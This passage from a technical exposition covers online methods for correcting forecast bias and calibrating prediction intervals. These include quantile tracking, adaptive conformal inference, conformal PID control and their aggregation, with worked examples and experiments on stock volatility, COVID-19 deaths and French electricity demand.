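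(1/T) Σ g_t = (θ_1 − θ_{T+1}) / (ηT)

The right-hand side shrinks as T grows, as long as the correction stays bounded. Suppose the raw errors y_t − f_t never exceed b in size. The update can be written as θ_{t+1} = (1 − η) θ_t + η (y_t − f_t), so when η is at most 1, the new correction is a weighted average of the old one and the latest raw error. If the correction starts at zero, it stays between −b and b, and the average bias is at most b/(ηT). In the instrument example, b is 5 and the average bias over 1,000 rounds is 0.05. Values of η between 1 and 2 overshoot but still keep the correction bounded, while at 2 or more it can grow without limit.

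The update has to use the error of the corrected forecast. If it used the raw forecast's error, a constant bias of 5 would keep lowering θ by 0.5 every round.

The correction also adds noise. It is an exponentially weighted average of past raw errors with a memory length of about 1/η. If those errors are independent with variance σ², the correction has variance σ² × η/(2 − η), which adds to the squared error of every forecast. The increase is 5.3% for a step of η = 0.1 and 0.5% for η = 0.01. A step of 0.1 therefore reduces the squared error only if the bias is larger than about 0.23 standard deviations of the error.

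### Gradient equilibrium

The miss g_t is the slope of the squared loss ½(y_t − f_t − θ)² at θ_t, so the bias corrector takes one gradient step per round. The cancelling sum also works for the slope of any other loss. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) generalized this in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*. They say a sequence θ_1, θ_2, … is in gradient equilibrium if the average of the slopes g_t(θ_t) tends to zero. With a constant step size, this happens exactly when θ_t grows more slowly than t. The individual slopes need not shrink, so the corrections may keep changing.

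For squared loss, equilibrium means that the forecasts are unbiased on average, and for pinball loss it means that a forecast quantile lies above the outcome as often as it should. Proofs that θ_t stays bounded usually show that the loss pushes it back toward zero once it is far enough away. Some losses never do this, and *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) gives the example of a linear loss, whose constant, nonzero slope cannot average to zero.

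In one experiment, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani corrected the predictions of a language model trained to predict how helpful people will find an answer. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs of responses and applied the correction to a validation set of about 1,000, with step sizes η of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The bias fell faster with larger steps, and the average loss hardly changed. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound b/(ηT) is b, b/10 and b/50 respectively, so it guarantees nothing at the smallest step size.

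Removing bias does not always lower the loss. In a demonstration on independent standard normal data, where the best correction is zero, the average bias went to zero with a step size of 0.2, but the average regret did not. By the variance formula above, the squared error stays about 11% higher than with no correction.

Zero average bias can also hide errors that cancel. A demand forecast that is 2 units too high on each weekday and 5 too low on each weekend day has no bias over the week. The remedy is to keep a separate correction for each group of rounds and update it only when that group occurs. The same proof then applies to each group, with the number of rounds in the group in place of T. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on predictions of how long hospital patients would stay, with groups for ethnicity and marital status, and the bias went to zero in every group.

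A correction with a constant step size has to relearn a seasonal bias every year. Debias++, a method in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), instead averages the bias of the forecast probabilities in a window around the same date in each of the past 20 years, then subtracts that average. It uses the window width that scored best over the previous three years. This suits stable seasonal errors, but a change that began last month would barely affect a 20-year average.

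### Tracking a quantile

A corrector for spread adjusts the half-width q_t of an interval from f_t − q_t to f_t + q_t. Let s_t = |y_t − f_t| be the size of the error, and let err_t be 1 if s_t exceeds q_t, which is a miss, and 0 otherwise. If α is the target miss rate, the right threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the errors' sizes, so the natural loss is the pinball loss at that level. Its slope with respect to q_t is −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a hit. A gradient step is therefore

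q_{t+1} = q_t + η (err_t − α)

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.005, so one miss and nine hits cancel exactly. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) call this method quantile tracking in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*. It also works for a single quantile if the signed error y_t − f_t replaces the absolute error.

Tracking each quantile separately can make the quantiles cross. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) treats this problem as gradient equilibrium under a constraint. Its method learns offsets that keep the quantiles calibrated and in order. The method is related to lazy gradient descent, which in its standard form updates a hidden set of values without enforcing the constraint, then outputs the nearest set that satisfies it.

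Adaptive conformal inference came earlier and adjusts a probability level instead of a width. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a list of past errors and use its 1 − α_t quantile as the threshold. The working level α_t starts near α and follows

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ (α − err_t)

where γ is the step size. After a miss, the level falls, so the next interval uses a higher quantile and is wider.

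This update is also a gradient step on the pinball loss. Let β_t be the highest level at which the interval would still have contained the outcome. If the new error is larger than 97% of the past errors, β_t is about 0.03. The interval misses the outcome when β_t is below α_t, so α_t acts as a forecast of the α quantile of β_t. The slope of the pinball loss at level α is then err_t − α. Adaptive conformal inference is thus quantile tracking applied to the errors' ranks. Since ranks always lie between 0 and 1, its guarantee does not require the errors to be bounded.

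### The long-run coverage guarantee

The proof for adaptive conformal inference has the same structure as the one for bias.

1. If α_t is below 0, the method asks for a quantile above 100% and issues an infinite interval. It cannot miss, so the level rises.
2. If α_t is above 1, the interval is empty. It always misses, so the level falls.
3. One update moves the level by less than γ, so α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
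4. Adding up the updates gives α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ Σ (α − err_t). Since the left-hand side is bounded, so is the sum of coverage errors.

The result holds for every sequence:

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

If the level starts at 0.1 and is updated for 500 rounds, the bound is 0.905/2.5 = 0.36 for a step of 0.005, and 0.95/25 = 0.038 for a step of 0.05. The first bound is loose for a target miss rate of 0.1 because it allows for intervals that cover too often. A separate bound for intervals that cover too rarely is tighter. The level can fall by at most α_1 + γ, so the number of misses exceeds its target by at most (α_1 + γ)/γ, which is 21 for the smaller step.

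| Step γ | Two-sided bound on the coverage error | Possible miss rates over 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.362 | 0% to 14.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.038 | 6.2% to 10.6% |

The smaller step needs 18,100 rounds, or about 50 years of daily forecasts, to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in either direction. The larger step needs 1,900. The error is usually much smaller, because the bound allows for the worst possible starting level. For the average path towards a fixed ideal level α*, Gibbs and Candès find that the distance |α_1 − α*| replaces the maximum in the bound. If the ideal level is 0.08, the expected error after 500 rounds is below 0.008 even with the smaller step.

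The guarantee holds only if the intervals are allowed to become infinite. Starting from a level of 0.1, a step of 0.05 makes the interval infinite after three misses in a row, and it stays infinite for about seven rounds. A step of 0.005 would need 23 misses in a row. On Amazon stock returns, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that adaptive conformal inference with a step of 0.1 kept coverage very close to the target but often returned infinite intervals. Limiting the intervals to a finite width avoids this but removes the guarantee.

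Quantile tracking avoids infinite intervals, but its coverage proof requires errors no larger than some bound b, which the user doesn't have to know. The interval never misses when the threshold q_t is above b and always misses when it is below zero, so q_t stays in a limited range. If the threshold starts at zero, the coverage error is at most (b + η)/(ηT). Summing the updates also shows that the number of misses above target exactly equals the threshold's net change divided by η.

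Gibbs and Candès tested a step of 0.005 on 90% intervals for the daily volatility of 12 stocks, measuring coverage over windows of 500 trading days. Their main comparison shows four of the stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. On these four, the adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when the fixed level failed badly. The adaptive method also did well on the other eight stocks.

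They also divided each error by the predicted volatility, so that a typical scaled error stayed similar in calm and turbulent markets and the corrector had less change to follow. Without this scaling, coverage varied much more at the same step size.

### Conformal PID control

Quantile tracking reacts only after an outcome arrives, and its steps have a fixed size. Conformal PID control adds two terms. Its name comes from the proportional-integral-derivative controllers that engineers use to hold a quantity such as temperature at a set value. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, write the next threshold as a sum of the three terms, with a minimum of zero:

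q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + r_t(E_t) + ŝ_{t+1}

The proportional term p_{t+1} is the quantile tracker, which moves up after a miss and down after a hit. In Liu and colleagues' version, the step is proportional to the range of recent errors.

The integral term is r_t(E_t), where E_t is the number of misses so far minus the target number. The function r_t is nearly flat when E_t is small and very steep when it is large. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani use K tan(E_t log t / (tC)), where K and C are constants. With C = 1, 50 excess misses after 1,000 rounds add 0.36K to the threshold, 200 add 5.2K, and about 227 make it infinite. With an infinite threshold, the next round cannot miss, so E_t falls. This guarantees long-run coverage even if the errors are unbounded, but for the tangent function the bound on the coverage error shrinks only like 1/log T, much more slowly than the tracker's 1/T.

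The derivative term ŝ_{t+1}, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani call a scorecaster, forecasts the size or a quantile of the next error. It lets the interval widen before a miss, for example at an hour when errors are usually large. If the scorecaster's output is bounded, the long-run guarantee still holds, because the other terms correct whatever error remains.

The scorecaster helped most when it had information that the original forecast had not used. In four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California during the winter wave of 2020–21, the official US ensemble's 80% intervals contained the actual number in two of ten weeks. Conformal PID's intervals contained it in seven. Its scorecaster used past forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states, while most models in the ensemble did not account for links between states. Ten weeks is a short test, and a better ensemble could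 have used the same data directly.

When the errors have no predictable pattern, a scorecaster only adds noise, as Angelopoulos and colleagues found in some of their tests on Amazon stock. On Google stock, the integral term steadied the coverage of a tracker with a very small step for most of the series, but coverage later began to oscillate. They attribute this partly to E_t counting errors since the start, so the long-run total can look good even when recent coverage is poor. Counting only the misses in a recent window would address this.

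### How fast a corrector follows a change

Suppose the errors are normal with mean zero and their standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. The correct 90% threshold rises from 1.645 to 3.290. At the old threshold the miss rate is 41%, so with a step of 0.05 the threshold rises at first by 0.05 × (0.41 − 0.10), or about 0.016 per round. The rise slows down as the miss rate falls. Repeating the average update

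q ← q + η [2(1 − Φ(q/2)) − 0.1]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, closes half the gap in about 85 rounds. Coverage has then recovered from 59% to 78%. Closing 90% of the gap takes about 350 rounds.

The time is nearly proportional to 1/η, so a larger step shortens it but makes the threshold noisier when nothing changes. The last two columns of the table approximate this noise for independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

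| Step η | Rounds to close half the gap | Rounds to close 90% | Standard deviation of the threshold | Resulting variation in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 428 | 1,755 | 0.05 | 1.0 points |
| 0.05 | 85 | 350 | 0.10 | 2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 42 | 174 | 0.15 | 3.0 points |
| 0.2 | 21 | 86 | 0.21 | 4.3 points |

The exact identity for quantile tracking gives the number of misses above the target number needed to move the threshold a given distance. Moving it by 1.645 takes 1.645/0.05, or about 33, extra misses with a step of 0.05, and about 165 with a step of 0.01.

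A bias corrector with a step of 0.05 halves a constant bias in 14 rounds. A quantile tracker is slower because it moves its threshold by the same amount however far the outcome falls outside the interval, whereas the bias corrector's adjustment is proportional to the error. With a step of 0.05, the tracker's threshold can rise by at most 0.045 a round. If the standard deviation rose tenfold, the threshold would take at least 165 rounds to close half the gap to its new correct value, even if every interval missed.

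Recovery is slower when the standard deviation drops back from 2 to 1, because almost every interval then contains the outcome and the threshold falls by only about 0.005 a round. Closing half the gap takes about 174 rounds, during which the intervals are too wide.

One remedy is to scale the step to the errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the largest error in a recent window. For a few hundred normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest is around 3, so the step is about 0.3. That closes half the gap in about 14 rounds, and the step grows as larger errors arrive. The simple bound for a constant step doesn't apply directly because the step now varies.

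Adaptive conformal inference measures its step on a different scale. If its list of past errors is very long and comes entirely from the calm period, a step of 0.005 closes half the gap in just under 80 rounds. In practice, new errors also enter the list, which widens the intervals sooner.

For gradual drift, Gibbs and Candès bound the average squared gap between each round's miss probability and its target. They assume that the series moves between hidden states and that the error quantiles stay fixed. If the ideal level moves by D per round on average, the bound is smallest when the step size γ is near √(2D), so quadrupling the drift doubles the best step. Their usual step of 0.005 would be best for a drift of 0.0000125 per round, or about 0.003 in a trading year. But the bound is loose. For a drift of 0.0001, it allows a typical gap of about 15 percentage points even with the best step.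 Since the drift is unknown in advance, later methods run several step sizes and combine them.

Fast corrections can also be too jagged to use. A trader who follows an erratic forecast pays for frequent trades, and a dam operator has to keep opening and closing gates. Romano, Zaffran and Tibshirani (2026), in *Momentum Smooths the Path to Gradient Equilibrium*, replace the latest slope with a running average:

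m_t = β m_{t−1} + (1 − β) g_t and θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η m_t

Momentum spreads each slope's effect on the correction over several rounds but leaves the total effect at η. With β = 0.95, the effect arrives on average 19 rounds later than without momentum. The long-run bound becomes only slightly worse when η is small.

Romano and colleagues tested momentum on 32,407 systematically biased hourly forecasts of water flowing into Shasta Reservoir in California. Without momentum, a step of 0.005 removed the bias quickly but gave jagged corrections, while a step of 0.001 gave smoother corrections but removed the bias more slowly. Adding momentum of 0.95 to the larger step smoothed the corrections and barely changed the average bias. They measure jaggedness by averaging the size of θ_{t+1} − 2θ_t + θ_{t−1}, which is zero when the correction moves in a straight line. A low value is useful only if the corrector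 still follows real changes, so it needs to be checked alongside the losses after a break.

### Good coverage from bad intervals

A corrector can reach its coverage target by alternating between intervals that are too wide and too narrow. *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2023) gives an extreme example in which the intervals alternate between zero and infinite width to meet a 50% target. Coverage is then 50% whatever the data, but the intervals contain no information.

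A badly tuned quantile tracker behaves similarly. Suppose the errors are standard normal, the target is 90% and the step is 10. Each miss raises the threshold by 9 and each hit lowers it by 1. The threshold jumps far above the errors, falls until the next miss and jumps again. It averages about 4.8, although 1.645 would be enough. Yet the coverage bound is tighter than for a small step, and almost every stretch of 100 rounds contains between 9 and 11 misses. Measuring coverage over shorter windows does not reveal the problem, because the misses are more evenly spaced than those of a well-calibrated forecaster, whose number of misses per 100 rounds would vary by about three.

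In their later paper, Gibbs and Candès credit this criticism to Bastani and colleagues (2022) and call it natural. They reply with experiments in which their newer method, which adjusts the step size, did not show such oscillations. Their earlier bound on each round's miss probability also addresses the criticism, because it squares the gaps, so positive and negative ones cannot cancel. But that bound requires a small step size, slow change and a model of how the data arise, none of which the long-run guarantee needs.

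Several measurements can detect the problem:

- **Mean width.** Among forecasts with equal coverage, narrower intervals are more useful.
- **Path length.** Susmann and colleagues add up the absolute changes in width from round to round. In the example this is 3.6 per round, compared with 0.018 for a step of 0.05.
- **Pinball loss.** The average loss in the example is nearly four times that of the correct constant threshold. Low regret and good coverage are separate properties, so both need reporting.
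- **Coverage by width.** In the example, intervals with a threshold above 2 cover 99.9% of outcomes and the others only 57%. If every interval had a 90% chance of covering given the past, both groups would cover about 90%.

A good interval should widen before a volatile day, so some changes in width are useful. A long path is therefore a warning sign only if the pinball loss is also high or coverage differs between wide and narrow intervals.

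Even among reasonable controllers, coverage is little help in choosing one. In one simulation, Liu and colleagues ran 343 PID controllers on the same forecasts with a coverage target of 90%. Each covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes. The standard controller's intervals had a mean width of 0.360, compared with 0.348 for the controller with the narrowest intervals, which could only be identified afterwards.

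## Running several correction speeds at once

A small step size keeps a corrector steady while the errors are stable, and a large one helps it recover after a change. Since nobody knows when a series will change, several methods run a set of correctors in parallel, each with its own step size or memory length. An aggregator then weights them by their past losses. The correctors all use the same forecasts, so running several adds little computation.

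Suppose two quantile trackers with steps of 0.01 and 0.2 aim for 90% coverage of standard normal errors. In a quiet period, the faster tracker's threshold is noisier, so its pinball loss is about 0.004 higher per round than the slower tracker's. If the standard deviation of the errors then doubles, the faster tracker's expected loss 21 rounds later is about 0.15 lower than the slower one's. Individual losses vary a lot, so an aggregator needs roughly 900 rounds to distinguish the trackers in the quiet period, but only about 20 after the change. A long memory therefore helps it find the best step size in a stable series, while a short one helps it switch to a larger step after a break.

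Combining correctors also breaks the simple proof of long-run coverage. If two correctors have thresholds of 1 and 3 and every error is 1.5, the first always misses and the second never does. With equal weights, the combined threshold is 2, which never misses, although the two correctors' average miss rate is 50%. The proof for a single corrector relies on the threshold moving only in response to that corrector's own misses. A combined threshold also moves when the weights change, so the proof no longer bounds its long-run miss rate.

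### Choosing among step sizes

*Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (Zaffran et al., 2022) introduced AgACI, which runs adaptive conformal inference with several step sizes. It combines the lower and upper bounds of the intervals separately, scoring them by the pinball loss at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. Bernstein online aggregation sets the weights using all past losses. AgACI replaces infinite bounds with preset limits, because a single infinite bound would make the average infinite.

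Zaffran and colleagues also studied how a badly chosen step size affects the intervals. When the errors are exchangeable, adaptation widens the intervals, and larger steps widen them more. For 99% intervals and standard normal errors, steps of 0.03 and 0.05 add 1.6% and 3.4% to the width. But adaptation improved coverage in a simulated series with strongly correlated errors, where each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus noise. Intervals that used a fixed level covered only 72.6% of outcomes, while steps of 0.01 and 0.05 covered 90% and 92%. As the correlation between errors increased, the step that gave the shortest intervals rose and then fell, so knowing that the errors are correlated doesn't make the choice easy.

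A simpler approach is to use the step size that has produced the shortest intervals so far among those that met the coverage target. In simulations, this covered too few outcomes, because a step size that has just met the target with short intervals probably did so by luck. AgACI with 30 step sizes covered at least 89.8% of outcomes at every strength of correlation tested, and had the smallest median width among the methods that reached the target. It looked worse on average width, which, unlike the median, reflects its occasional very wide intervals. On French electricity prices in 2019, it covered slightly too often and its intervals were slightly wider than those of a well-chosen single step size. Zaffran and colleagues did not prove that AgACI keeps the long-run coverage guarantee of its correctors.

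DtACI, from Gibbs and Candès, combines the correctors' working levels instead of the ends of their intervals, and adds fixed share so that every step size keeps some weight. The experiments used eight step sizes, each double the last, from 0.001 to 0.128. With this setup, the recommended learning rate for 90% intervals is 2.76. Suppose two correctors have working levels of 0.10 and 0.02, and the outcome is at the edge of the interval for level 0.05. The first corrector's interval misses the outcome, giving a pinball loss of 0.045, while the second's covers it, giving a loss of 0.003. This round raises the second corrector's weight relative to the first's by 12%.

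The simulation mentioned earlier, in which fixed share adapted faster than Bernstein online aggregation, had three stretches. The mean jumped back and forth by a small amount in the first, a large amount in the second, and a small amount again in the third. AgACI was slow to raise its average step size in the second stretch and never lowered it in the third, so its coverage errors remained large. DtACI adjusted its step size both times. When the mean drifted at a steady pace, the two methods did almost equally well, because one step size was good enough throughout.

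Gibbs and Candès bound DtACI's average excess loss over n consecutive rounds by two terms. The first, for finding a good step size, is of order √(ln n / n). The second, for following the series, is of order √(P/n), where P is the total movement of the ideal level. The bound is too loose to use as a limit. With the eight step sizes above and n = 500, the second term is at least 0.23 even if the ideal level never moves, while a perfectly calibrated 90% interval has an expected loss of 0.045.

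DtACI guarantees long-run coverage only if the learning rate and the share both shrink to zero. But the aggregator would then respond less and less to new changes, so Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping both constant or nearly so. Coverage can then stay slightly off target forever, although the gap was too small to matter in every example they examined.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes SAOCP, which varies the correctors' starting times instead, using the strongly adaptive approach described earlier. As Susmann and colleagues explain, AgACI and DtACI let every corrector contribute throughout, while each of SAOCP's correctors can have positive weight only for a limited time. Each round, SAOCP starts a new corrector at the last combined threshold. The corrector's lifetime is a constant times the largest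 power of two that divides the round number. If the constant is 1, a corrector that starts in round 95 lasts one round, and one that starts in round 96 lasts 32.

All the correctors use the same rule for their steps, which shrink as a corrector gets older and are proportional to D, an upper limit on error size that the user has to supply. With a 10% miss rate, a corrector that has run for n rounds moves like a quantile tracker with a step of about 1.9D/√n. Setting D high to be safe can therefore make the threshold very noisy. For example, if D is ten standard deviations of the errors, the step after 1,000 rounds is still 0.6 standard deviations.

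Like other strongly adaptive methods, SAOCP has a regret guarantee for intervals of every length, while DtACI's guarantee requires choosing one length in advance. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' tests on time series and image classification, SAOCP had better coverage over short windows and smaller prediction sets than earlier methods.

Bayes-DtACI, from Jun and Ohn, keeps DtACI's weighting but smooths the correctors. It replaces the 0 or 1 for a hit or miss with

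Φ((s − ψ)/τ)

where s is the size of the error, ψ is the threshold, Φ is the standard normal distribution function and τ sets the amount of smoothing. With τ = 0.5, an error 0.1 above the threshold counts as 0.58 of a miss, and one 0.1 below it counts as 0.42.

Jun and Ohn tested the method on 6,000 rounds in which the scale of the noise changed every 1,500 rounds, from 1.0 to 1.8, then 0.7, then 1.4. The method's cumulative coverage was closer to 90% than DtACI's when the noise was very heavy-tailed, and the difference was smaller with normal noise. The coverage theorem applies to a threshold drawn at random from a normal distribution around ψ, but the test used the mean of that distribution, which can have noticeably different coverage. For standard normal errors and τ = 0.5, a single smoothed corrector settles at a threshold of about 1.84 instead of 1.645 and covers 93.4% of outcomes rather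 than 90%. The gap is smaller when the errors are large relative to τ.

### Weighting controllers by width and misses

Conformal PID control has three settings, so a grid of step sizes isn't enough. PID-Expert, from Liu and colleagues, runs 343 controllers, one for each combination of seven step sizes, seven strengths of the integral term and seven values of the constant that determines how sharply that term rises. The controllers share forecasts, past errors and a scorecaster, but each responds to its own misses. A single controller with their average settings would not be equivalent, because it would respond to only one history of misses.

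Since the controllers have similar coverage, the aggregator also compares their widths. The loss of a controller with half-width q is

2q/B + λ × (1 if it missed, 0 if not)

where B is the width of a 90% interval estimated from an initial period. A controller of typical width therefore loses about 1 per round, plus λ when it misses. The multiplier λ depends on the coverage of the reported interval, which uses the weighted average of the controllers' thresholds:

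λ ← max(0, λ + 0.02 × (1 if the reported interval missed, 0 if not, minus 0.1))

λ starts at zero, rises by 0.018 after a miss and falls by 0.002 after a hit. Exponential weighting with fixed share then sets the weights. If the reported interval misses too often, λ rises and the weights shift towards controllers that miss less often.

The multiplier probably had little influence in practice. For standard normal errors and a constant threshold, a 90% interval minimises the expected loss only when λ is about 2.9. When λ is below about 0.76, a narrower interval has a lower expected loss, however often it misses. Raising λ from zero to 0.76 takes 38 more misses than the target number. In the jump simulation described below, the worst 500-round window averaged 13.5 excess misses, enough to raise λ by only 0.27. The aggregator therefore seems to have favoured narrow controllers most of the time,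 while the controllers' own feedback kept coverage near 90%.

Liu and colleagues prove two separate results. On any interval, the weighted average of the controllers' losses exceeds that of any single controller by a limited amount, as with ordinary fixed share. The comparison uses the values of λ that occurred. They also show that the average miss rate after T rounds is at most

0.1 + λ_T / (0.02 T)

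This follows from adding up the changes in λ, and it would hold for any way of choosing the intervals. It limits undercoverage only if λ grows more slowly than T. If every controller's threshold were always too low, no weighting could fix this, and λ would grow forever. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues assume that whenever λ is large, the reported interval's miss rate is below 10% by some fixed margin. Expected undercoverage then shrinks like 1/√T. The result does not limit overcoverage.

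They tested the method on simulated series of 6,000 rounds, repeating each test 100 times. The forecast was always zero, and the outcomes were normal with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the outcomes stayed at zero in the stationary test and drifted in the smooth test. In the jump test, the mean alternated between −0.075 and 0.075 in the first and last thirds, and between −1.5 and 1.5 in the middle third. Each pair of numbers in the table is the interval score, for which lower is better, and the coverage in the worst 500-round window. The score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, all divided by the average error of a simple reference forecast. Methods rank in the same order under this score as under the pinball loss.

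| Method | Stationary | Smooth drift | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DtACI | 3.661, 87.8% | 5.940, 87.0% | 4.796, 86.1% |
| AgACI, adapted to combine levels | 3.658, 87.5% | 5.862, 87.0% | 4.732, 84.8% |
| Standard PID controller | 3.788, 89.2% | 5.367, 88.8% | 4.596, 88.8% |
| Controller with the largest weight | 3.694, 88.4% | 5.262, 86.7% | 4.504, 86.7% |
| Equal average of all 343 controllers | 3.757, 89.1% | 5.323, 88.7% | 4.558, 88.8% |
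| PID-Expert | 3.705, 88.6% | 5.267, 87.3% | 4.507, 87.3% |

PID-Expert scored better than the standard controller in all three tests, and its intervals were about 2% narrower, but its coverage in the worst window was lower. Always using the controller with the largest weight gave slightly better scores than PID-Expert but lower coverage. The equal average had better coverage in its worst window but wider intervals.

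On the stationary series, PID-Expert did worse than both DtACI and AgACI. Its mean width was 3.338, compared with 3.298 for DtACI and 3.290 for the correct constant interval. Even with a perfect constant interval, chance alone would lower coverage in the worst window to about 87%. PID controllers exceed that because feedback spaces their misses more evenly, so PID-Expert's higher coverage in the worst window isn't evidence of better intervals.

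The large advantage over DtACI and AgACI in the other two tests is partly due to the set-up. Both methods had to convert their working levels into widths using a fixed standard normal distribution. When the mean is 1.5 or −1.5, the correct 90% threshold is about 2.78, which corresponds to a level of 0.005 under that distribution, so close to zero that one ordinary update can change the width greatly. In practice, these methods usually make this conversion with recent errors, as Liu and colleagues did in their other tests.

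One of those tests was the simulation in the previous section that compared the widths of 343 controllers. PID-Expert had a mean width of 0.352, which closed two-thirds of the gap between the standard controller and the best controller in hindsight. DtACI and AgACI had a smaller mean width, 0.337, and the best scores. But they covered slightly less than 90% overall, and their coverage fell to 82% and 81% in the worst 100 rounds, compared with 85% for PID-Expert.

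The real data were hourly bicycle rentals in Washington and electricity demand from factories in the Chinese city of Ordos. Liu and colleagues used four forecasting methods on each series, making eight cases, and enlarged the set of controllers to 729. PID-Expert's intervals were 4.8% to 6.6% narrower than the standard controller's on the first series and 1.7% to 3.3% narrower on the second. PID-Expert had a better interval score than the standard controller in all eight cases, but it had the best score of all the methods in only one and tied for best in another. AgACI had the best score outright in five. The equal average beat PID-Expert in three cases, all by small margins. PID-Expert is therefore a sensible way to avoid tuning a PID controller, but AgACI and DtACI are also worth testing when choosing a corrector.

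### Fitting the forecasts with several memories

MELO, which Wang and colleagues developed for point forecasts, uses correctors that combine several forecasts and remove their shared bias in one step. Each corrector fits a weight for every forecast and a constant term by least squares, minimising

Σ γ^{t−1−s} (y_s − w · z_s)²

over past rounds s, plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z_s contains the forecasts for round s and a 1 for the constant term. The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, and the constant term absorbs the shared bias.

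The discount γ sets the memory length h. MELO runs correctors with a range of memories and gives their forecasts to MLpol together with the raw forecasts. The raw forecasts are there in case no correction is needed. Apart from constants and smaller terms, its total squared error is at most the smaller of

- the error of the best raw forecaster, and
- the error of any changing combination of the forecasts, plus dT/h + hP for the best memory h in the grid,

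plus a term of order √(NT). The terms dT/h and hP are the costs of noise and lag described earlier, where d is the number of fitted coefficients and P is the total movement of the combination's weights. N is the number of forecasts and correctors that MLpol combines. The result requires bounded data and also assumes that the fitted weights stay bounded, which forgetting alone does not ensure. If a short memory contains almost no information about some combination of the forecasts, the weights can become very large.

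The grid of memories can be coarse. The main experiment used 15 correctors with memories from 20 to 5,000 days, each about 1.5 times the one before, and a sixteenth that gave old data full weight. If the best memory is between 20 and 5,000 days, the closest one in the grid makes dT/h + hP at most 2% larger than its minimum.

### French electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown

Wang and colleagues trained seven models of daily electricity demand in France on data from 2012 to 2018, then left them unchanged. The test ran for 746 days, from January 2019 to mid-January 2021, and included the 56 days of the first COVID-19 lockdown. MELO received no lockdown dates or information about government policy. All methods used actual temperatures instead of forecasts, so errors in real use would be larger. The table shows the root mean squared errors of point forecasts, in megawatts.

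| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLpol on the raw forecasts | 690.5 | 2,452.7 | 907.0 | 1,004.0 |
| Best single memory, chosen in hindsight | 657.9 | 1,168.3 | 585.4 | 687.5 |
| MLpol on the correctors only | 653.9 | 1,073.6 | 584.1 | 673.2 |
| MELO | 623.1 | 1,086.1 | 579.3 | 655.8 |

MELO's error was 34.7% lower overall than the error from weighting the raw forecasts alone, and 55.7% lower during the lockdown. Because the measure squares the errors, those 56 days account for about 63% of the reduction in total squared error. Without them, the error still falls by about 22%, from roughly 776 to 608 MW.

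Before the lockdown, the best single memory was about 1,000 days. It fell to 44 days during the lockdown and rose to over 3,000 days afterwards. MLpol moved weight to the fast correctors as soon as the lockdown began. Including the raw forecasts reduced the error by 31 MW before the lockdown but increased it by 12 MW during the lockdown. MELO also did better than the best fixed mixture of all 23 raw and corrected forecasts, which had an overall error of about 684 MW.

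Adaptive Kalman filters are an alternative to a grid of memories. A Kalman filter models the weights as drifting at random, and updates them more strongly when the assumed drift is faster. Adaptive versions estimate this drift from the data or average over several assumed values. Wang and colleagues tuned three adaptive filters on data from 2018 and tested each with the same raw forecasts and MLpol. The best filter, VIKING, had an overall error of 680.5 MW, compared with 708.7 and 722.8 MW for the other two. MELO had a lower error than all three in every period, and the overall differences were statistically significant. But VIKING achieved 93% of MELO's reduction in error compared with weighting the raw forecasts, so having some adaptive correction mattered far more than the choice of method.

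Wang and colleagues also tested TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, giving it all the past data each day. Its error during the lockdown was 2,943.6 MW. When it also received an index of government restrictions, the error fell to 1,132.6 MW, slightly above MELO's. Adding the forecast that used this index to MELO's pool reduced the overall error from 655.8 to 621.1 MW, and including it in the least-squares fits as well reduced it to 601.9 MW.

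On two other datasets, where the forecasters made almost the same errors, MELO's gains were below 0.5%. When errors are this similar, the differences between forecasts contain little information about the error, and the constant term can remove only the part of the error that persists from round to round. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the correlation between the forecasters' errors on validation data before adding this kind of correction.

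The experiment tested only point forecasts, so it provides no evidence about calibration or interval width. A user who needs a distribution could apply one of the interval correctors to MELO's output. Errors from before a large correction could then be misleading, since the corrected forecast may be much more accurate than the forecasts that produced those errors.

### Correcting a foundation model without retraining it

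Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on many datasets so that they can forecast a new series without further training. Retraining them takes a lot of computation, so users normally leave them unchanged. Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) introduced AdapTS in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*. AdapTS trains a small linear forecaster on the series as data arrive and averages its forecasts with the foundation model's.

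The linear forecaster maps the last L values to the next H. It represents the series by its frequencies and drops the highest ones, so it has fewer coefficients to fit. When M new rounds arrive, it updates the least-squares solution with the Woodbury identity, which requires inverting an M × M matrix instead of an L × L one. With 500 past values and updates every 50 rounds, the matrix is 50 × 50 instead of 500 × 500. The procedure runs on a single ordinary processor.

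AdapTS computes two sets of exponential weights for the two forecasts. The slow set uses all past losses, and the fast set uses only those from a fixed number of recent updates. A third exponential weighting combines the two sets according to their past performance. The aggregator itself therefore runs at two speeds, rather than a grid of speeds.

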